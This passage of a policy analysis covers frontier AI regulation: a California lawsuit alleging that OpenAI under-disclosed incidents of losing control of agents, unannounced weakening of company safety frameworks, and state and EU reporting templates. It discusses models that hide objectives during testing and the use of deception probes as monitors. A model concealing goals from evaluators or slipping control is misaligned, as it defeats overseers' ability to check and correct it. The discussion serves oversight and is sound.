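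California's first big case against a frontier developer followed in November, and it appears to rest on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names two grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice, so the state might still rely on SB 53 indirectly.

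Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about safety. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

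SB 53 fits these facts only loosely. Most of its categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. Developers send incident reports to OES and do not have to publish them. The allegation of misleading statements is the closest match, but SB 53 covers it only if the statements concerned catastrophic risk or OpenAI's compliance with its framework. The state can challenge misleading safety claims of any kind under the Unfair Competition Law.

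The penalty under the older law is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be about $265,000. The maximum would have been $53 million if SB 53 had applied to every incident. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who relied on them. The other remedies probably matter more to OpenAI. The state wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and binding orders to stop the practices.

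The suit also shows how much an investigation can add to a published report. Bonta's office announced its inquiry in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Less than seven weeks later, it alleged more than 80 incidents, while the public knew of 27. The suit's claims remain allegations, and the two numbers may partly reflect different definitions of an incident. But a reader who had only OpenAI's disclosures would not have known about the discrepancy.

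OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. The state later recommended independent testing at every stage, which would strengthen the law by bringing in outsiders before an incident. At present, they mostly come in after one.

### Frameworks that change without notice

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework but allows it to change that framework. The developer may then report accurately that it followed its rules, even though they are weaker than those for its previous model. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the Code, a signatory must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed.

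*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much of this change readers can learn from the companies' own explanations. Zhu split the public frameworks of 12 developers into individual commitments and traced 710 of these between consecutive versions. A change was material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act or how binding the commitment was. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

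Eight revisions, with 392 material changes between them, came with an account that Zhu could test in this way. In these accounts, the companies clearly announced 140 of the changes (36%) and left out 118 (30%). They indicated the other 134 only in general terms, for example by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. Zhu's headline figure of 64% "silent" changes counts both the omitted changes and those indicated only in general terms.

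| Revision | Material changes | Not clearly announced | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

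xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions. Naver's figures are less reliable than the others, since only a summary of its earlier version is public.

Across all 12 revisions that Zhu traced, including xAI's, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

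Zhu gives the example of Google DeepMind, which used to set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with 2020–2024 rates. The new version refers only to historical rates, without a number, though the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". METR could point out that 1.97 was very close to Anthropic's threshold because that threshold was a number. An evaluator who found the same acceleration at Google DeepMind would now have no numerical threshold to compare it with.

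The exact percentages should be read with some caution. Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions. The only other coders were Claude models, and some of the changes they judged were to their own developer's frameworks. They agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only in general terms. The result also depends on what counts as one commitment. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict figure fell from 64% to 49%. Different coders or units would change the numbers, but probably not enough to show that most changes were visible.

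Readers can compare two versions of a document to see what a company changed, but only while both are public. Zhu could not retrieve three known versions, and found nine files that companies had replaced without giving them a new version label. Anthropic has a changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Zhu does not claim that companies conceal changes deliberately. The people who write an announcement may just describe the parts of the revision that they worked on and care about.

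The new laws have not obviously helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five since, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend. Zhu thinks this is because both laws require the wrong thing. A company can justify a revision at length without listing what it changed, and Anthropic did much the same when it moved to version 3.0. Zhu wants developers to list each material change and its direction. A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, would provide most of this information. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions but did not publish one for version 3.0, the largest.

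The AI Office receives every signatory's framework and every update, so it needs no new rule to compare the versions itself and ask about any commitment that has disappeared.

### Claims that tests cannot support

Even an honest report that follows an unchanged framework can claim more than its tests can show. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this is now a general problem. Behavioural tests record what a model does, so they can show that it has an ability or measure how often it makes a certain kind of error. According to the paper, they cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

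Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and compared the model access that each one's evidence seems to require with the access independent testers usually get. They rated Article 55 of the AI Act amber because special access arrangements could close the gap, and SB 53 red because closing the gap would require forms of access that independent testers do not yet have.

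Their basic point is right, but it is strongest for a model that hides perfectly. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the tests would expose such an objective 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would expose it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. Behavioural tests therefore provide some evidence that a hidden objective is absent, but less when the model is better at hiding. Anthropic's risk report uses this reasoning when it argues that the company's models are bad at acting covertly, though the evidence for that also comes largely from watching how models behave.

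The red rating for SB 53 is harder to defend. The law asks developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. A company can do that honestly by writing that it looked for signs of deception and found none, but that its tests might have missed them. The mismatch appears when a company instead states flatly that its model is not deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu also overstate how far California retreated from the vetoed SB 1047. They say SB 53 dropped civil penalties, but it kept them.

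They propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method, a linear probe, is a simple statistical test for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that goes with deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare in ordinary use. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe run on 100,000 responses will catch about 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 999 honest ones. Fewer than one in ten alarms will be genuine, so someone will still have to investigate every alarm.

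Seth and Sankarapu do not think these methods are ready to replace behavioural tests, and propose trying them first within voluntary arrangements. The obstacle is that an outsider needs access to the model's internal activity to run a probe. METR did not have this access in its recent work at Anthropic, though it saw many internal records. Article 92 may let the AI Office go further, since it allows access by technical means beyond the ordinary programming interface. Until an outsider gets that access, a developer that reports finding no deception should also state how likely its tests were to find it.

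## Writing one report for several regimes

A developer that sells the same frontier model in Europe and California can write most of its safety report once. A full EU Model Report contains nearly everything California requires, but a system card that satisfies SB 53 may include only a small part of what a Model Report contains. New York and Illinois have since passed laws closely modelled on SB 53, and both laws begin to take effect in January 2027.

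### What developers may reuse

Under SB 53, a developer that publishes the required information inside a larger document, such as a system card, "shall be deemed in compliance", according to AGORA's copy of the act. This rule applies separately to the basic product facts and to the risk summaries, so a card could meet the first requirement but not the second. The rule covers only the transparency report, so a large developer still has to publish its framework and send OES its summaries of the risks from internal use.

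The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) lets a signatory give the AI Office its Model Report through a public link and refer to material the Office already has instead of sending it again. The signatory can also link to its published model specification and to external evaluators' reports.

One Model Report can cover several models only if the risk assessment of one can't be understood without the others. Suppose a company uses a large model to teach a small one, and argues that the small one is safe to release because it scored lower than the large one on every dangerous task. Readers would need the large model's results to follow that argument, so one report could cover both. If the company launched two unrelated models on the same day, it would need two reports, even if the same team had tested both.

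Neither law treats compliance with the other as sufficient. California's law lets another government's requirements replace its own only for incident reporting, and only if those requirements are federal. OES may designate a federal law that is at least as strict, and developers can then follow that law instead.

A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would go much further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which is separate from the law Illinois later passed, would shield developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers that already have a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for the Code. This would save work, but a signatory's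 Model Report goes to officials in Brussels, so people in Illinois might see less than if the developer had to publish the protocol and transparency report.

### A crosswalk between the two reports

The table compares a Model Report with a large developer's SB 53 report. "Required in summary" includes cases where the law requires only a high-level description.

| Item | Model Report | SB 53 report |
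|---|---|---|
| Developer's website and a public contact | Absent | Required |
| Release date, languages and types of output | Absent | Required |
| Intended uses | Required | Required |
| General restrictions on use | Absent | Required |
| Architecture and training | Required in summary | Absent |
| Intended behaviour and system prompt | Required | Absent |
| Results of risk assessments | Required | Required in summary |
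| Test methods, elicitation and comparisons | Required | Absent |
| Random samples of inputs and outputs | Required | Absent |
| Reasons for release, with safety margin | Required | Absent |
| Safeguards and security measures | Required | Required in summary, as steps taken under the framework |
| Limits of the safeguards | Required | Absent |
| Role of external evaluators | Required | Required in summary |
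| Plans for the next six months | Required in summary | Absent |
| Findings that change AI risk more widely | Required | Absent |

California requires seven of the fifteen items, and a Model Report already contains four of those seven. The other three are product facts that would fit on half a page. An SB 53 report, however, contains only four of the Model Report's twelve items, three of them in summary.

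SB 53 requires publication, so a company would have to make at least the overlapping parts of its Model Report public rather than just send them to California. SB 53 also covers extortion or theft by a model acting alone, which the Code does not name. A company that assessed only the Code's four named risks might therefore have nothing to summarise on those crimes. The Code's Transparency chapter requires a public contact for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, while SB 53 requires one that any person can use.

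A company that starts from the Californian report has far more to add. To turn the hypothetical four-sentence cyber summary into a Model Report entry, it would need to add nearly all the detail about the test. It would also have to provide the same detail on manipulation, which SB 53 does not cover as such, and explain why it considered the remaining risks acceptable.

It is therefore better to write for the Code first and shorten the text for California. A summary takes an afternoon to write if the full record exists. But if testers did not save their transcripts or note which safeguards were on, the company may have to rerun the tests.

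### A layered document

A practical way to serve both regimes is to divide the material by reader.

| Part | Contents | Reader | When due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public core | Test methods and results, safeguards, role of external evaluators, main reasons for release | Anyone; the AI Office by link | At launch |
| EU annex | Transcripts, hazardous details, security measures, future plans, full justification | AI Office, through a secure channel | At launch, or up to 15 business days later after an interim report |
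| Californian page | Product facts, and where to find each risk summary in the core | Anyone | At launch |
| OES summary | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

The public core of the report would be a good system card, which would serve as the company's voluntary publication, supply the risk summaries for SB 53, and make up most of the Model Report. Each result should have a label showing which law's risk categories it falls under, because a test of online manipulation belongs in the Model Report but does not normally concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

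The Californian page should be short. After the product facts, it could list the four summaries SB 53 requires, each with a page reference to the core. An official could then check in a few minutes whether anything was missing, which is hard with a 200-page card.

The OES summary has to stay separate because it has its own timetable and may concern a model that the company never releases. Staff should also avoid copying it from the core, because tests for release often cover what a hostile customer could do, while OES needs to know what an employee could do with an unrestricted model, or what the model might do with access to the company's own systems.

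Suppose a signatory launches a model on Monday 1 March 2027. The core and the Californian page must be public that day. If the company qualifies for the extension, it can send an interim report on 1 March and the rest of the Model Report by 22 March, so it should first write the parts of the annex that belong in the interim report. On a quarterly schedule, the next OES summary would be due on 31 March. If the model is still among the company's most capable, an updated Model Report would normally follow by September.

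If a company divides the material, the parts may contradict each other. In the invented cyber evaluation, the correct range included the danger threshold and the careless one did not. If the annex gave the correct range and the core gave the careless one, the annex would be evidence that the company knew the correct range. The company would then struggle to rely on the good-faith exception to SB 53's ban on misleading statements. A single internal list that gives each evaluation a number and one agreed result would help prevent this.

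The Code requires an updated Model Report to have a version number, a date and a changelog. Developers often correct their system cards after launch, so a Model Report that links to a card should link to a fixed version. Otherwise the company could change part of its report without telling the AI Office.

Layers also make it easy to leave out a regime. A model trained with 4×10^25 operations needs the core and the annex but not the two Californian parts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that by May 2026 only three models had passed California's threshold and about fifteen more lay between the EU's threshold and California's. The true number above California's is probably higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret. None of the three models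 was Anthropic's, yet Anthropic already refers to SB 53 in its cards.

### What developers have adopted

All of these reports depend on a framework, because both laws require developers to assess each model by their own rules. Frameworks are therefore a good place to look for signs that companies are moving towards a common template.

The evaluator METR has written a template that any company can copy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It uses the voice of an imaginary developer and leaves gaps for real companies to fill in. The version of 13 August 2025 drew mainly on the Code, and secondarily on elements METR found in companies' existing safety policies. An earlier version followed the Code's third draft.

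By 18 November, seven weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, METR had revised the framework to cover California too. A key now shows whether each passage comes from the Code or the AI Act, from SB 53, or from neither. The revision also adds a section on reporting the risks of internal use, which SB 53 requires. It keeps most of the August structure, so a company that had built its framework for the Code would not have needed to start again.

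In the August version, the example risk tier for chemical and biological weapons began at more than 100 deaths and left out radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and includes all four kinds of weapon. A company that copied the August tier without checking it against SB 53 could have overlooked an attack that seriously injured 80 people.

The big developers have taken the same approach, but with separate documents. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. Its September 2026 system card cites that framework for both the Code and SB 53. OpenAI's counterpart is the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the Code among other legal requirements. Google DeepMind has stayed closer to its own format, publishing a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework.

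Anthropic and OpenAI therefore each have a compliance framework alongside an older safety policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the act. If a company published only its compliance framework under the act, it could put its firmest promises in the older policy, and breaking them would not by itself violate this requirement. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to what the company said about managing catastrophic risk.

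It is hard to say how much of this convergence came from the law, because the laws drew on companies' existing practices, as Stelling and colleagues showed for the Code's third draft. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the final safety chapter sets a minimum that "goes far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, because most measures may have had a precedent at some company while no company was doing all of them.

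CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the Code, the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. The nine differed mainly in which models and harms they covered. CSIS doubts that Europe exported its rules to America, and attributes the similarity to the same people and companies taking part in both places. For instance, Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 before leading the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the Code's Transparency chapter and co-wrote the California report that led to SB 53.

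### New York and Illinois

An amendment brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) closer to California's law by replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also delayed enforcement until January 2027. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also accepts a system card that contains the required items.

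Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expects companies that already comply with the other two laws to need only modest adjustments until 2028 (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
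| Transparency report | Before or at launch | Before or at launch | Before or at launch, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |

The main new requirement in Illinois is the audit, which no other state requires. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required one from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted copies of everything the developer published under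 the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether the model is safe. A company could pass the audit by carefully following a weak framework. But the auditor could compare a published risk summary with the records behind it, which neither California nor New York requires anyone to do. The EU annex and the internal list of evaluations would give the auditor most of the material for this comparison.

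Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries could affect the format of these reports. Illinois has the same system card rule as California, but in the Senate's text that rule covers only the product facts and the contents of the risk summaries. The format requirement is in a separate paragraph, so a card that satisfies California might still fall short if a computer could not easily extract the summaries. The Senate's text does not define "machine-readable". A cautious developer would publish a small data file with the card, with fields for the model version, the risk, the test and the result.

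The start date for Illinois transparency reports is slightly uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027 for registration and 2028 for the framework. The Senate's text set no separate date for transparency reports, but the risk summaries in those reports must describe assessments made under the framework. A company that already publishes the same material for California loses little by assuming January 2027.

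New York's requirements could diverge again. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Morrison Foerster, the office may impose further reporting or publication requirements, so developers should keep the state-law page easy to extend.

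Companies' complaints about redundant paperwork are more convincing for the smaller filings than for the main report, since one system card can serve all three states. Once all three laws fully apply, a large developer on the default schedule would send each state four summaries of internal risks a year, or 12 in total. The business groups that opposed SB 53 called even one state's quarterly schedule unnecessary. A serious cyber incident could also require reports to three states within 72 hours or 15 days, and to the AI Office within five days. The states could remove much of this work by accepting a shared form.

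### The federal position

The three laws may already work as a national rule. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their best models in those states as well as elsewhere. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes them as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set".

The Trump administration wants a single, light federal law that overrides state laws. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. Another order, in June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies can let the government examine models before release. Neither order repealed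 a state law.

In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would also require two audits a year of the leading developers, where Illinois requires one. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

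Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the November midterm results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks they could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Developers should therefore prepare for the state laws as written. If Congress does act, California and New York can accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of their own. The Senate's version of the Illinois act lets a developer meet the whole act by following a designated federal law, but only if that law also requires equivalent independent audits. The voluntary arrangement of June 2026 would not qualify.

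### Arguments over a common template

A common template would make reports easier to compare and less work to write. At present, a reader who wants to know how many attempts each of three companies allowed in its cyber tests may have to search hundreds of pages, and may find that one company never gave the number. If all the reports had the same fields in the same order, the reader would easily notice the omission.

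However, shared headings would not make the conclusions comparable. The Code does not prescribe the risk tiers in METR's example, as METR notes in its August version, and METR invites developers to choose others. Two companies could both write "below tier 2 for cyber offence" in the same box and mean different things.

Companies might also treat the template as the most they need to do. METR warns of this in its November revision, saying it does not believe that its example is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. METR also would not recommend the example if the laws did not exist. A company that copied it word for word would have a document that looked complete and was associated with METR, but that METR considered inadequate.

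Methods can also go out of date quickly. METR's August 2025 example sets its cyber tier at a model that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. That was a sensible warning level at the time, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale. A template that still covered only eight-hour problems would do little to distinguish leading models from one another.

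The loss of voluntary detail is harder to predict. A template based on SB 53 would have no section for model welfare, health advice or evaluation awareness. A company's lawyers might advise cutting chapters on these topics, partly because each additional claim about severe risks could later prove misleading. But companies also publish these chapters to impress customers and researchers, and a template would not remove that incentive.

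The argument over templates becomes more serious if Congress copies one of the state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It identifies four gaps:

- nobody systematically verifies that companies keep their commitments;
- the commitments do not have to meet any minimum standard;
- no agency can update the rules as the technology changes;
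- the government gets no emergency powers, even if a company finds that a model already on sale poses a catastrophic risk.

Illinois and New York have partly filled two of these gaps. Illinois will have audits, and New York's new office can add reporting requirements. Neither state has filled the other two gaps. New York's legislature originally passed a version that required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, but the amended act has the same framework requirement as California's law instead. A federal law that combined the best parts of the three states' laws would still let a company write a lax framework, follow it and pass its audit.

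*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker argument against minimum standards, because a law can, as the Code does, require a company to keep risks acceptable without prescribing a method. The argument also supports the advocacy group's point about updating. California can revise SB 53 in its next session, whereas Congress may take years to amend a law even when most members agree it needs changing.

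The factual part of a report is the best candidate for standardisation. A common data file could record the model version, the active safeguards, the number of tasks and attempts, the result, the margin of error, the danger threshold and the name of any external evaluator. Developers could still invent better tests and write as much as they liked outside the file. Illinois has created the need for such a file but has not specified its fields. If each company designs its own, outsiders will have to write a separate program to read each one. New York's office may be able to prevent that by adopting a single format through rulemaking, and an agency can add a field much faster than a legislature can amend an act.
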